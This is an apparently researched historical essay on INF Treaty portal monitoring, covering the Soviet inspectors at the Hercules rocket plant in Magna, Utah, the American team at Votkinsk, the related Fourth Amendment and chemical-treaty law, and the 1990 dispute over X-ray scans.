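Whether an inspector's action counts as a search usually depends on a test from a 1967 Supreme Court opinion, which asks whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society would accept that expectation as reasonable. In 1974 the court ruled unanimously that a Colorado health inspector had not carried out an unreasonable search when he walked onto a company's outdoor grounds without permission to judge how thick the smoke from its stacks was, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Air Pollution Variance Bd. of Colo.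 v. Western Alfalfa Corp* (1974). A Soviet inspector counting trucks from outside the fence at Magna would intrude less than that. Hercules could not reasonably expect privacy about when a truck left or how long the truck was. This is the main reason watching exits raises less legal difficulty than entering a plant.

The difficulty returns when an inspector looks inside a vehicle. Unlike a truck's length, the contents of a sealed crate are private, so opening the crate is a search. Stockton and his co-authors also saw problems in guarding a perimeter, because inspectors might detain people, search vehicles or aim intrusive instruments into the site. They recommended short detentions, no searches of private passenger cars, and instruments that picked up little beyond what the treaty required.

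The rules at Magna largely met those recommendations. Inspectors had to keep delays short and could not open anything too small to hold a Pershing II first stage, which excluded every employee's car. The Soviet Union also chose not to install an imaging system there, although it reserved the right to do so. The rules fit less well with the study's advice that inspectors should search a commercial vehicle only if the regulated plant owned or leased it. Some of the trucks at the Hercules gate probably belonged to suppliers and haulage firms, and Hercules could not waive those firms' rights. The usual answer would be that a driver who enters a site knowing the conditions has accepted them, so the government would have needed to make sure that drivers knew the conditions.

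### When a search needs a warrant

If opening a truck was a search, the government needed either a warrant or an exception. The Supreme Court had held in 1967 that the warrant rule covers commercial buildings, though businesses can expect less privacy there than people can at home. A business owner named Barlow later turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. When a court ordered him to admit the inspector, he refused again and sued. He won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1978, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011) recounts. But the justices also made warrants for such inspections fairly easy to get. A judge can issue an "administrative" warrant without evidence that a business has broken any rule, so long as the business was chosen for inspection under reasonable general standards.

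An administrative warrant suits a single visit better than a permanent guard post, since it would be odd for a judge to authorise thirteen years of daily searches in advance. The government's alternative was the exception for closely regulated industries, which the Supreme Court had applied to firearms dealers, mines and, in June 1987, a New York junkyard. Businesses in these fields expect inspectors, so the government can send them without a warrant if the rules substitute for one. The owner must know that inspections will be regular and follow objective criteria.

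Hercules made explosives for the armed forces, so it was used to inspectors. The INF Treaty also met the requirement of clear rules better than the draft chemical treaty of four years later. Stockton and his co-authors criticised that draft for not stating how often routine inspections would occur, while the INF Treaty fixed the place, the term and the size of object that inspectors could examine. But a treaty that opened one named plant looks more like a special burden on one company than the regulation of an industry. Hercules entered the rocket business knowing that safety officials would inspect it, but it could not have expected Soviet officers. A court could plausibly have ruled either way.

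Consent removed the need to find out. If the owner agrees freely, the government needs neither a warrant nor evidence of wrongdoing.

### What the lawyers argued

American lawyers debated the limits of treaty inspections in 1988, while the two governments were preparing the gates. In *Arms Control Inspection*, published in the New York University Law Review, Koplow (1988) argued that the United States could carry out many of the procedures negotiators were considering, but that some would need a warrant and others would be unconstitutional in any form. He wanted negotiators to use the Fourth Amendment as a guide before they agreed to inspections, so that a court would not strike them down later. Under his analysis, watching the exits of one plant whose owner had agreed is one of the easier cases. The hard cases are surprise searches of private sites whose owners object, and the United States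 had already withdrawn its proposal for inspections at any time and place, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Constitution.

Tanzman wrote about inspections without warrants in the Yale Journal of International Law the same year, and later concentrated on how to make such inspections legal. In the study with Stockton and Kellman, he proposed getting waivers from contractors, using the exception for closely regulated industries to inspect chemical plants, and protecting trade secrets by law. Tanzman also wanted to prevent companies from getting court injunctions to stop inspections, since these would put the United States in breach of its treaty. He preferred to let the inspection go ahead and allow the company to sue for damages.

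Thomas Connolly's *Does the Constitution Limit On-Site Inspection?* appeared in *Arms Control Today* in June 1988, the month the INF Treaty took effect. Hercules might have put the same question to a court. In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, Carnahan cites Connolly, Koplow and Tanzman for the growing doubts about whether the United States could fully carry out a ban on chemical weapons. Carnahan thought the problems were serious but solvable.

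Tanzman's idea of replacing injunctions with damages drew the sharpest criticism. Pilon, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that it treated the right against unreasonable searches as something the government could violate for a price. He also attacked the closely regulated exception because under it, the more often the government inspects an industry, the less it has to justify each inspection. The law professor Rotunda (2017) found it telling that supporters of the chemical treaty conceded the constitutional problem but limited the courts' power to deal with it instead of amending the treaty. These objections are strong against forcing inspectors on an unwilling company, but much weaker against an arrangement like Magna's, if the company really was willing.

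Carnahan was more concerned with trade secrets. He argued that confidentiality rules do not work without penalties for inspectors who break them or compensation for companies that suffer. Dismissal is a weak penalty if a stolen process is worth millions, and immunity may protect an inspector from prosecution. Carnahan proposed that the new chemical inspectorate should make it policy to waive immunity when a government presented credible evidence of industrial espionage. At Magna, only Moscow could have waived immunity. Stockton and his co-authors noted that another possible remedy was to treat a lost secret as property the American government had taken and must pay for.

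### How later law treated private chemical firms

The Chemical Weapons Convention made this debate practical. Countries began signing it in January 1993, and the Senate approved it in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and lets an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, send inspectors into plants that make or use chemicals suitable for them. Many of those plants are private. Hersey and Ventura wrote in *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (1998) that the treaty, unlike other arms control treaties, let foreign inspectors search private businesses in the United States. They were right about entry, but by then the Soviet team at Magna had had the right to open a private company's shipments for a decade.

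There are two kinds of inspection. Routine inspections cover plants that have declared their chemicals, and most plants can receive no more than two a year. A challenge inspection follows an accusation by another member country and can take place at any site, declared or not. In September 1996, Richard Shiffrin, a Justice Department lawyer, told senators that the government would proceed as follows if an owner refused (Justice Department, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons*, 1996).

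| Inspection | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|
| Routine, at a declared plant | The government seeks an administrative warrant |
| Challenge, at a declared plant | The government seeks an administrative warrant |
| Challenge, at an undeclared site | The government may need a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law or the treaty |
| Challenge, at an undeclared site, without enough evidence for a warrant | The inspection does not go ahead, and the United States still complies with the treaty |

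The last row depends on a clause in the convention that lets a government consider its constitutional duties on property and searches when it decides how much access to give in a challenge inspection. The United States therefore no longer had to choose between breaking a treaty and breaking its own Constitution. The clause also left a gap in verification, because a cheat at an undeclared site could refuse entry and hope that the evidence was too weak to persuade a judge.

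Congress wrote the warrant rule into law. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 6725*, requires the government to get an administrative warrant from a judge before any routine inspection the owner has not agreed to. The hearing takes place without the owner unless the government asks otherwise. Shiffrin expected most inspections to go ahead by consent and noted that the chemical industry strongly supported the treaty. The industry's main trade association had publicly backed the negotiations years earlier, while raising concerns about lost secrets. Hersey and Ventura still thought the system unconstitutional. They doubted that the Justice Department could meet the standard for a warrant in most challenge inspections, and objected to a ban on injunctions in the bill before Congress in April 1997.

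Pilon also endorsed the law professor John Yoo's argument that only officials answerable to the American people can exercise federal power, which would bar foreigners from conducting searches under an American law. According to the Federalist Society, the Senate addressed this objection by requiring American officers to be present at every inspection, from the Defense Department at military sites and the Commerce Department elsewhere. American escorts from OSIA had already been present at the Magna inspections, though for reasons of security and reciprocity.

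Private companies gained most from the written agreements that govern inspections at individual plants. Many firms can ask for one, and the bill that Shiffrin defended gave the owner the right to help prepare it and observe the negotiations, as far as the treaty allowed. The bill also kept inspectors away from research, pricing and personnel data where possible. Hercules had none of these rights in 1988. American and Soviet officials wrote the rules for its gate, and the company could influence them only through OSIA.

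## July 1988 to 1989: The first year at the gate in Utah

Colonel Anatoly Samarin and his team of 22 men landed in Salt Lake City on 2 July 1988. They had flown from the Soviet Union to Travis Air Force Base in California, stayed overnight and continued on an American military cargo plane. One more inspector had reached Utah a few days earlier, according to Deseret News, which explains why a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, counts 23. The first team was smaller than the treaty's limit of thirty, although The Moscow Times reports that thirty inspectors moved to Utah in June.

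Representatives of the governor, the city and OSIA met the Soviet inspectors at the airport, along with reporters and 13 schoolchildren from Magna with a banner that read "Utah Welcomes Soviets". The children had folded 1,000 paper cranes, a symbol of peace since a Hiroshima schoolgirl with cancer made them after the atomic bomb. Samarin told the Soviet newspaper Izvestiya that the welcome was a "great ceremony", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

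The Americans then showed the team the fence, the exits and the portal. Samarin told Colonel Connell, the senior American escort, that as a courtesy his men would not start work until 5 July, because 4 July was the American national holiday. The Soviet right to watch the plant had begun on 1 July, so for four days anything could have left unobserved. The delay carried little risk for the Soviets, since Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors a year earlier and nobody expected one to leave the plant.

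### Watching a working factory

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Samarin told a New York Times reporter that the inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals. If each man worked one day in three, about seven of the 22 were on duty at once. If he had three full days off between shifts, the number was five or six. Those on duty had to cover the portal, the plant's two other exits and the fence, which they patrolled at random times, usually on foot. Walking the fence's full two miles would have taken about 40 minutes.

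Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, or about three an hour if traffic ran evenly day and night. The inspectors watched every vehicle that left, but most needed only a look because they were too small to hold a Pershing II first stage. When the Americans declared a load of at least that size, the driver had to take it along the portal road to the inspection area. There the inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 m long and 1.02 m across.

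The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* describes the Soviet equipment as three long, thin white sticks with black numbers marking the metres. For Votkinsk, the Americans were preparing a large infrared instrument that would show each container's outline on a screen. One American official wondered which would work better at minus 40 degrees. The sticks suited the job in Utah, where the inspectors mostly needed to know whether an object exceeded a stated size. They also suited Hercules, because they could measure only a rocket motor's dimensions.

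Loaded motors needed more care than ordinary freight. A photograph in the official history shows Soviet inspectors in anti-static suits examining a motor that has just left the plant, while an American linguist and Robert Erickson, OSIA's senior technical manager at Magna, help to answer a question. The inspectors had to wear the suits, presumably because a spark of static electricity can ignite solid propellant.

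For the first three months the team had no proper building at the gate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its portal building arrived from the Soviet Union by air cargo in late July, as four prefabricated modules with two small booths for the other exits. American officials inspected the shipment at the airport before sending it on to Magna. In early October the modules went onto concrete foundations, and American escorts installed the wiring, back-up generators and monitoring equipment with help from the Soviet inspectors. By mid-October the inspectors were watching the portal traffic from inside the building.

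Traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television followed during the first treaty year, but the complete system took longer. The modules served as a data centre and shelter. *Russian Inspection Station*, a web page by Desert Fog about the buildings' later fate, lists Russian appliances and furniture among the contents, which men on 24-hour shifts would have needed. The Americans had their own inspection building beside the modules, and a shelter where the inspectors could examine vehicles out of the weather.

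About a year after the inspections began, Lajoie wrote in a status report that he hoped the American post at Votkinsk would eventually become "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity". The Soviet post at Magna, outside a plant with no working Pershing line, was probably close to that from the start. A team there could check that Hercules was not shipping Pershing stages, but it had little chance of catching a violation. The first year in Utah therefore tested whether a private factory could keep working with foreign inspectors at its gate, but hardly tested whether they would detect cheating.

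### Why the Soviet team did without X-rays

The Soviet Union kept its right to imaging equipment at Magna but did not use it. The official history records this choice in a chapter on the Federation of American Scientists site but gives no reason. The most likely reason is that the inspectors did not need the equipment.

X-rays mattered more at Votkinsk than at Magna, because the Americans at Votkinsk had to tell two similar missiles apart inside sealed canisters. In the status report *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie explained that an X-ray machine would let his inspectors rule out "a missile inside of a missile", meaning an SS-20 in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. Hercules shipped rocket motors from Magna one stage at a time and did not assemble missiles there, so inspectors could settle most cases with a rod and a tape measure.

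They could not settle every case. In theory, Hercules could have put a Pershing stage inside a bigger container and declared it as a motor for a legal missile. Without an X-ray machine, the Soviets would have had to hope they chose that container for one of their eight openings a year. But anyone who wanted to make Pershing motors secretly had little reason to do it at the one American plant with Soviet inspectors outside. Lajoie admitted that the same objection applied to the scheme he feared at Votkinsk, but he still wanted an X-ray machine there. Votkinsk, though, was turning out near-copies of a banned missile every month, while the Pershing line in Utah was idle.

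Cost may also have mattered, since the inspecting party had to buy its own equipment and ship it to the site. Soviet officials were wary of American X-rays at Votkinsk, and may have seen that these would be harder to oppose if their own team had been X-raying American motors in Utah. The official history includes no Soviet document on the decision, so any ranking of these motives is a guess.

Hercules gained from Moscow's decision not to install an X-ray machine. An X-ray of a solid-fuel motor can show the hollow channel through the propellant, whose shape governs how the motor's thrust changes as it burns. Soviet missile engineers would have found such images useful. The decision is modest evidence that Moscow did not want the Utah post mainly to collect rocket technology, since it gave up the best tool for doing so. The evidence is only modest because Moscow had reserved the right to install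 the machine later.

### What the escorts controlled

As Lajoie had promised, escorts were always at the site while the inspectors worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On the day of his status report, the Americans were hosting 41 Soviet inspectors. Thirty of them were at Magna, where Lajoie had about as many Americans.

Soviet teams on short visits to American missile bases walked through the buildings, so the hosts hung tarpaulins over computer consoles. Hercules did not have to cover its production lines, because the resident inspectors never went inside. The escorts at Magna had to worry about what the inspectors brought into the country, what they saw when a container was open and whom they met.

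Control of what the inspectors brought in began at the airport. Lajoie pointed out that they had fewer privileges than diplomats, and that customs and immigration officers routinely searched their luggage and technical equipment. An official told the Los Angeles Times for *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988) that the Soviets "grumbled" about how thorough these searches were, because Soviet officials treated American bags more lightly. The Soviet Union could have responded by searching American bags more strictly, but the article does not report that it did.

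The hosts also controlled the inspectors' social life. People in Utah were curious about the inspectors and sent OSIA's office at Magna many requests for interviews, speeches, appearances at local events and visits to private homes. The Americans passed each request to the Soviet team chief, who chose which to accept, and OSIA staff drove the inspectors to every event and stayed with them.

Inspectors could not visit private homes. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces this rule without giving a reason, but it was probably that an escort could not easily follow every conversation at a dinner party. Many people in Magna worked for Hercules or knew someone who did, so an inspector who made friends there might have gained a source inside the plant. A speech to a service club carried less of that risk.

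The treaty barred escorts from the inspectors' living quarters. American officials worried that an inspector might buy parts at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops, and build an eavesdropping system in his flat. Searching his luggage at the airport would not have prevented this, because he would have bought the parts after he arrived. The United States could look for such equipment only from outside, by watching what he bought or detecting the equipment's signals.

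### Spying: what people feared and what they documented

In June 1988 the United States rejected eight of Moscow's proposed inspectors because it suspected they were spies, according to unnamed sources cited by the Los Angeles Times. The sources said seven of the eight were meant for Magna. American counterintelligence officials considered the Hercules plant the site most exposed to spying that the treaty did not allow. One said that the Soviets had listening posts and agents on both coasts "but none in middle America", and that he wanted to keep it that way.

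Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah, had the same concern before the Senate approved the treaty. According to Deseret News' *Work done*, he predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, while the United States would send hired technicians. Hatch also worried about the other defence companies within the 50 km inspectors could travel. Hercules could fence its plant and train its staff, but a firm 30 km away had no inspectors at its gate and perhaps no reason to expect them nearby.

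The rejections give Hatch's fear some support, though less than the newspaper's headline suggests. The eight men had past links to Soviet intelligence, but not necessarily through operations against the United States. A Soviet officer who spoke English and had lived abroad was quite likely to have such links. The American side had recruited people with similar careers. Lajoie, Englund and Connell had all been military attachés in Moscow, a job that includes collecting military information. The Soviets rejected none of the Americans proposed.

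American officials did not necessarily trust the inspectors they approved. They had long disagreed about whether to keep known agents out or to admit them and watch whom they met. One source told the Los Angeles Times that the United States might knowingly admit an agent and then try a "wine, women and song routine" on him. The newspaper did not know whether officials had identified more than eight agents.

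The official history reports no case of spying by a resident inspector at Magna, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred. Harahan, who wrote the book, was OSIA's own historian, and his preface notes that the Defense Department and other agencies reviewed the manuscript at length before approving it in February 1993. A successful spy would not have left a record for him to find, and the government might have removed any case it had uncovered.

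The inspectors could also learn useful information without breaking a rule. Anyone who stands at a factory gate all year can see how often large loads leave and how big they are, and a rocket engineer could match some of those sizes to particular missiles. The counts would have given Moscow an idea of how fast Plant No. 1 was making motors unrelated to the treaty. The negotiators had accepted this disclosure because inspectors could not check shipments without seeing them leave.

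### What Hercules lost

The official history cites only one documented complaint from the company, in a Washington Post article of 1 June 1988, a month before the Soviet team arrived. The history mentions no later protest from Hercules and gives no figure for lost working time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Notes* list the chapter's sources, which include OSIA's weekly reports and an interview with Szatkowski, OSIA's commander at Magna, but no Hercules documents or interviews with Hercules employees. Any complaints the company made privately or to the Air Force could easily be missing from the history.

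Hercules probably spent more time helping with the inspections than waiting for them, though this rough estimate rests on assumptions. If 450 vehicles a week were each delayed two minutes at the gate, the drivers would have lost a total of 15 hours a week, which is small for a company with about 4,000 workers in Utah. Hercules also had to supply some of the escorts. If it kept one employee at the portal around the clock, that would have taken 168 hours a week, or the work of at least four full-time people.

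Averages would not show the worst kind of disruption, in which a motor is held up for a day because two governments disagree about a measurement. That could delay a missile programme, and the customer might blame the manufacturer. The official history describes a serious dispute of this sort in 1990, but it happened at Votkinsk, not in Utah.

### Flats, a swimming pool and a new chief every two months

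The inspectors first lived in the Sun Arbor Apartments on North Temple, a few blocks from the Salt Lake City airstrip where they had landed. OSIA offered them two sites for a permanent home, and they chose a five-acre one in West Jordan. Construction began in October 1988. The Americans briefed the Soviet chief on progress every week and took inspectors to see the site.

The $1.6 million complex had flats for 30 people, a clubhouse, a swimming pool, a spa, a tennis court and a jogging path. The team moved in on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans at Votkinsk moved into their own permanent quarters. The dates were probably close because each side was watching the other's building work and would not have wanted its own people to be in temporary rooms long after the other's had left theirs.

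Magna seems to have taken the inspectors calmly. Before they came, Time described the town as a blue-collar mining community "unfazed" by the prospect. Robyn Levesque, president of the parent-teacher association at a local elementary school, told the Deseret News that residents wanted to make the inspectors part of the community and perhaps invite them into the schools. "We want the children to understand that Russians are people too," she said. During July and August the inspectors spoke to service clubs, community groups and business organisations, and they were especially keen on sports events.

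Most of this evidence comes from organised occasions. People who disliked having Soviet officers in Utah were unlikely to host them, so the evidence gives a better picture of the hosts than of public opinion.

Samarin said on arrival that his group would stay for two or three months, and the list of Soviet chiefs compiled by the Federation of American Scientists shows that Moscow kept replacing them about that often.

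| Soviet team chief | Period at Magna |
|---|---|
| Anatoly Samarin | July to September 1988 |
| Vyacheslav Kharlamov | September to December 1988 |
| Vyacheslav Yevdokimov | December 1988 to February 1989 |
| Viktor Kozlov | February to April 1989 |
| Vyacheslav Lebedev | April to June 1989 |
| Aleksandr Kuznetsov | June to August 1989 |
| Anatoly Samarin | August to October 1989 |

Szatkowski held his post from April 1988 to September 1989, so he dealt with six Soviet chiefs and saw the first of them return. By May 1991 nine men had served 18 tours as chief, and Samarin had served four of those. The repeat postings preserved some experience on the Soviet side, though a new chief still had to take over his predecessor's discussions midway. The official history does not explain the short tours. The Soviets may have kept them short to share out an attractive posting, or to prevent officers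 from growing too close to their hosts.

### What the two chiefs settled

In the first few weeks Samarin met Szatkowski and Erickson every day. They discussed how inspections would run at the portal, how the Soviet equipment would travel to Utah and who would prepare the ground for it, and what the permanent housing should be like. Some of these questions took more than a year to settle.

As the routine settled, the Soviet and American chiefs met weekly. They coordinated inspections with the plant and reviewed plans and schedules for the site, including its grading, foundations, sewage and electricity.

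Szatkowski often could not answer a Soviet question on his own. OSIA's headquarters coordinated the replies with other departments in Washington, which considered whether the treaty required or allowed what the Soviets wanted and whether it was reciprocal with the treatment of American inspectors at Votkinsk. This slowed the answers to small requests, but it also discouraged the local staff from making concessions on their own that officials in Washington would regret.

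The weekly meetings settled minor problems. The two governments took larger ones to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, which had started work in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on the two portals. Its negotiators knew about the problems there because both teams reported to their capitals. The agreement that the two sides signed in December 1989 included many of the solutions.

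Soviet officials at Votkinsk also frequently talked to Englund and Connell about how the Americans were treating the inspectors at Magna. The two colonels took turns commanding the American team at Votkinsk, and when they came home they often flew on to Utah to hear about the problems directly. They needed the information because they were still trying to get Soviet approval for their own equipment, above all the X-ray machine.

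## 1988–1990: The American inspectors at Votkinsk and the dispute over X-rays

Colonel Englund landed in Moscow with the first American team on 1 July 1988, a year and a half before the X-ray machine was finished. He and 18 other inspectors flew on to Votkinsk, where an advance party of five had been working since 21 June. One of the five, the Marine Corps intelligence officer Scott Ritter, recalls in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* (2019) that the planners had imagined scales, infrared sensors, cameras and X-rays that would give inspectors a simple go or no-go signal for each vehicle. The team instead started with clipboards and tape measures.

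Ritter blames the timing. The two governments agreed on resident inspectors only weeks before they signed the treaty, and they left technical experts to settle the details afterwards. He writes that this was a "near disaster" in practice. His judgment comes from an opinion piece written 31 years later, but the delays in the two years after the signing support it.

### Thirty people on two and a half acres

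At first the Americans stayed in a hotel in the city, and Soviet escorts drove them to the plant for each shift. Their compound covered about 2.5 acres beside the plant's road and rail line, 50 yards in front of the main exit. Each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, and the four worked in pairs. They also had to patrol a 4.7 km fence, about one and a half times as long as the one in Utah.

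During the first year, Soviet builders put up three dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna. In January 1989 the U.S. Air Force sent ten cargo flights to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, where the temperature was −38°F and the snow was more than three feet deep. On 10 June the Americans held an open house for more than 200 guests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, V. G. Tolmachev, the plant's director, told them that the two governments were "reconstructed here in miniature".

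The Americans lived at the plant's gate, while the Soviet team in Utah lived in a suburb. On paper, both teams could travel up to 50 km with an escort's permission. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the American team in February 1991, wrote in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that inspectors had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and that the hosts refused about half the time. On an outing, escorts kept them to the place and activity they had named. She still enjoyed her time there, and remembered dinners at a dacha and an Easter service that lasted over two hours.

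When inspectors need the host's permission to exercise a right, the host decides how much they can use it. The inspections were reciprocal, so the American team at Votkinsk and the Soviet team in Utah worked under the same rules, but their daily lives differed.

The Soviet Defence Ministry had hastily hired a group of young women with language degrees to work at Votkinsk, where most of the Americans were men. Despite the escorts, at least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times. In Utah, OSIA did not let Soviet inspectors visit private homes. As of June 1989, neither side had caught an inspector doing anything illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989).

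### A contractor's employees as inspectors

For the first six weeks, OSIA used teams that it had trained for short visits to missile bases and replaced them every 15 days. It could not run a permanent post that way for 13 years. A private company, Hughes Technical Services, had won the contract for the work. Its first employees arrived in mid-August 1988 under Jerry Porter, and within a month there were 23 of them, including civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs.

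Lajoie said that five OSIA officers supervised the site and dealt with the plant's managers and the Soviet escorts. The contractor's staff ran and maintained the equipment and also helped with the monitoring. Sanders, who provided the team's medical care, sat 12-hour shifts several times a week in a small metal building, watching the traffic that left the plant.

Senator Hatch was right that the United States would send hired technicians, but he did not mention that they could give the team continuity. After October 1989 most American site commanders stayed for only one to three months, while Sanders was still at Votkinsk 21 months after she arrived. If other Hughes employees stayed as long, they provided much of the team's knowledge of earlier work at the site.

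Private companies therefore worked on both sides of the exchange. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant that Hercules owned, and Hughes supplied most of the American inspectors at Votkinsk. Hughes did its part under a paid contract, whereas two governments had chosen Hercules.

### What inspectors could check by hand

When an SS-25 left the plant, the inspectors stopped and measured its railcar, then climbed in and squeezed along the canister to measure that too. By June 1989 they also had an infrared scanner that measured vehicles as they passed, and 28 television cameras, compared with the Soviets' four in Utah. None of this equipment could show what was inside a canister.

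The Americans could have canisters opened eight times a year. Soviet workers moved the railcar into a building with controlled temperature and humidity and took off the front of the canister, and the Americans looked in with flashlights. Lajoie admitted that they could hardly see past the third stage, which was nearest the opening. He was concerned about the second stage, because it was only slightly longer than an SS-20's. The Americans wanted an optical instrument they could push into the canister to measure that stage.

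Opening canisters deterred cheating because the Americans chose which ones to open. But they had at most 16 openings between June 1988 and the end of February 1990, and every other missile left with only its outside measurements checked. With a scanner they could look inside every canister and still open some to check the scanner.

### The commission and the memorandum

Problems that the site commanders could not solve went to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva. It consisted of a Soviet and an American delegation, so it could act only if both governments agreed.

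After 18 months of meetings, Ambassadors Steven Steiner and Mikhail Strel'tsov signed a Memorandum of Agreement on 21 December 1989. It took effect the same day. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, covers the inspectors' radios, their telephone lines and even the model of their printers. Its main rules for the two gates were these:

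| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles whose interior inspectors could examine | Railcars, and trucks with a cargo section, at least 14 m long | Any vehicle able to hold cargo at least 3.25 m long and 1.02 m across |
| Weighing of vehicles | None | None |
| X-ray or other imaging | Every declared missile as large and heavy as an SS-20 | None |
| Opening of declared missiles or stages | Eight canisters a year | Every stage above the threshold |
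| Exits | One road and one rail line | One road, plus two exits for smaller vehicles |

The memorandum gives no reason for cutting the length threshold in Utah from 3.68 m, the length of a Pershing II first stage, to 3.25 m. The cut was nearly 12 per cent, too large to be explained by measuring error, since the two sides agreed to tolerate differences of only 3 per cent. The negotiators may have wanted to catch a stage that left the plant without the structure that joins it to the next stage.

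The end of weighing probably mattered more for Hercules, because the inspectors could now look inside a long trailer even if its load was too light to be a Pershing stage. Either government could bring back weighing with six months' notice, once the two had agreed on the scales.

The memorandum also gave Moscow something in return for its decision to do without X-rays in Utah. If the Soviet Union did not install an imaging machine, its inspectors could look at and measure every large stage that left the plant, not just eight a year. This was a good exchange for Hercules, which had secrets to protect. Opening each container took time, but the inspectors learned only what the outside of a motor looked like. Either side could cancel the arrangement, and the Soviets would then have kept their access for at least nine months while they built a machine.

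Some rules dealt with hazards peculiar to a rocket plant. Trucks carrying nitroglycerin did not have to stop at the gate. The Soviets could measure each type of truck once, and after that the Americans gave them 30 minutes' notice before one drove through.

Other clauses protected the host from the inspectors' equipment. The inspecting party had to send a list of the equipment in any shipment ten days ahead, and the host could watch the inspectors install, test and run it. If a device turned out to have a capability unrelated to the treaty, the inspectors had to stop using it and take it out of the country. They also had to give the host any operating manual, and discuss it, before using it.

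### How CargoScan worked

The American X-ray system, which had the trade name CargoScan, used a 9-million-volt accelerator. This was far stronger than a hospital X-ray machine because the rays had to pass through a railcar, a canister and part of a missile. The Los Angeles Times put its cost at $6 million to $14 million. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican opponent of arms agreements, complained that the system should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988.

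Part of the delay came from Soviet requests for test results and technical documents. American officials privately called those requests reasonable. With enough power and a wide enough view, the machine could have revealed details of the SS-25's motors, even the composition of the propellant. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure that let both sides control what the machine could see:

1. The escorts opened the railcar, the Americans measured the canister, and the escorts closed the car again.
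2. The Americans calibrated the machine while the Soviets watched.
3. The Soviets fixed two markers to the outside of the car to show where the beam should go on and off. They also gave the Americans the figures for setting the height of the detectors.
4. The Soviets attached small radiation detectors to the car, both inside and outside the permitted area.
5. The Americans hitched the car to a cable and pulled it past the fixed beam at about 15 to 18 cm a second.
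6. Both sides read the detectors. If the beam had covered too much, the Americans had to erase the image and start again.
7. An inspector and an escort signed two paper copies of the image for the monthly report.

The permitted image was very small. It ran along the cylindrical part of the second stage, 307 cm long, with 25 cm to spare at one end and 7 cm at the other. The Americans could record only a strip along the top of the missile and a strip along the bottom, and the 139 cm band between them had to stay blank. If the SS-25's canister was about as wide as the SS-20's, each strip was less than 40 cm high.

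The strips were enough to measure the stage. They showed the upper and lower edges, which gave the diameter, and where the cylinder ended and the case began to curve inwards, which gave the length. Each dot in the image represented about 7 mm, so the 20 cm difference between the two second stages would have spanned roughly 28 dots. The blank band covered most of what a rocket engineer would have wanted to see, including the hollow channel down the centre of the propellant.

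The Soviets chose where to put the markers, but that would have done little to help them cheat. The image had to include both ends of a stage 307 cm long. If the canister had held an SS-20, one end would have been in the wrong place.

### The Soviet objections

The Soviets had laid the foundation for the CargoScan building, a rail spur and a wall to contain the radiation, and most of the system was in place by mid-November 1989. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, after both sides had signed the memorandum. In February they tested the machine and declared it ready.

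In late February Soviet officials objected to the way the X-ray system stored images on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the safety rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each objection and cited the treaty and the memorandum as his authority, but the Soviets disagreed.

Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel, as well as reveal design secrets. The worry about the fuel was probably unfounded. The memorandum's figures for the strength of the beam and the speed of the railcar imply a dose of about 0.1 rad at the wall of the car, roughly a tenth of the dose from a typical hospital CT scan. The worry about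 secrets was more serious, because it depended on whether the Americans kept to the agreed strips.

### 1 to 9 March 1990

On Thursday 1 March the plant announced that a railcar carrying a missile would leave. The Americans measured the car and the canister by hand, and Lifflander remembers the lights failing briefly while they were inside. Peterson then asked for a scan. The Soviets refused to move the car to the machine because they had not agreed that the machine was ready.

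Neither side wanted to force a decision immediately, so they moved the car into the climate-controlled building in the American compound, where it stayed for eight days. The inspectors could watch it constantly there while senior officials in both capitals looked for a solution.

Lifflander writes that the Soviet guards laid their weapons on the floor and played catch with the Americans using a foam football. He wrote partly to rebut a Washington Post column by Rowland Evans and Robert Novak, who had claimed that the guards drew pistols on unarmed technicians. He says the guards carried Kalashnikovs and never pointed them at anyone. The Defence Ministry was fining the plant for late delivery. The Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half joking, whether they would like to contribute.

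On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials announced that the car would leave at once and that others would follow without scans. Peterson said the Soviets had denied the United States its right to image the missile. He called for photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. The Americans saw three stages, so the missile was apparently an SS-25. The car then left the compound. Lifflander also reports that the Americans saw three stages, but says the Soviets opened the canister before they demanded that the car leave.

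Two more railcars followed it. The Americans measured them by hand and objected, but had no way to stop them. The official history dates these departures to the same day, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) dates all three cars' departures to the Saturday.

The two unopened canisters added little military risk, because the Americans had been letting most missiles leave without a look inside since July 1988. But the Americans now had a working X-ray machine and an agreement that, in their view, let them use it. If they had accepted unscanned departures in March, they would have found it hard to insist on scans in April.

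### The protest

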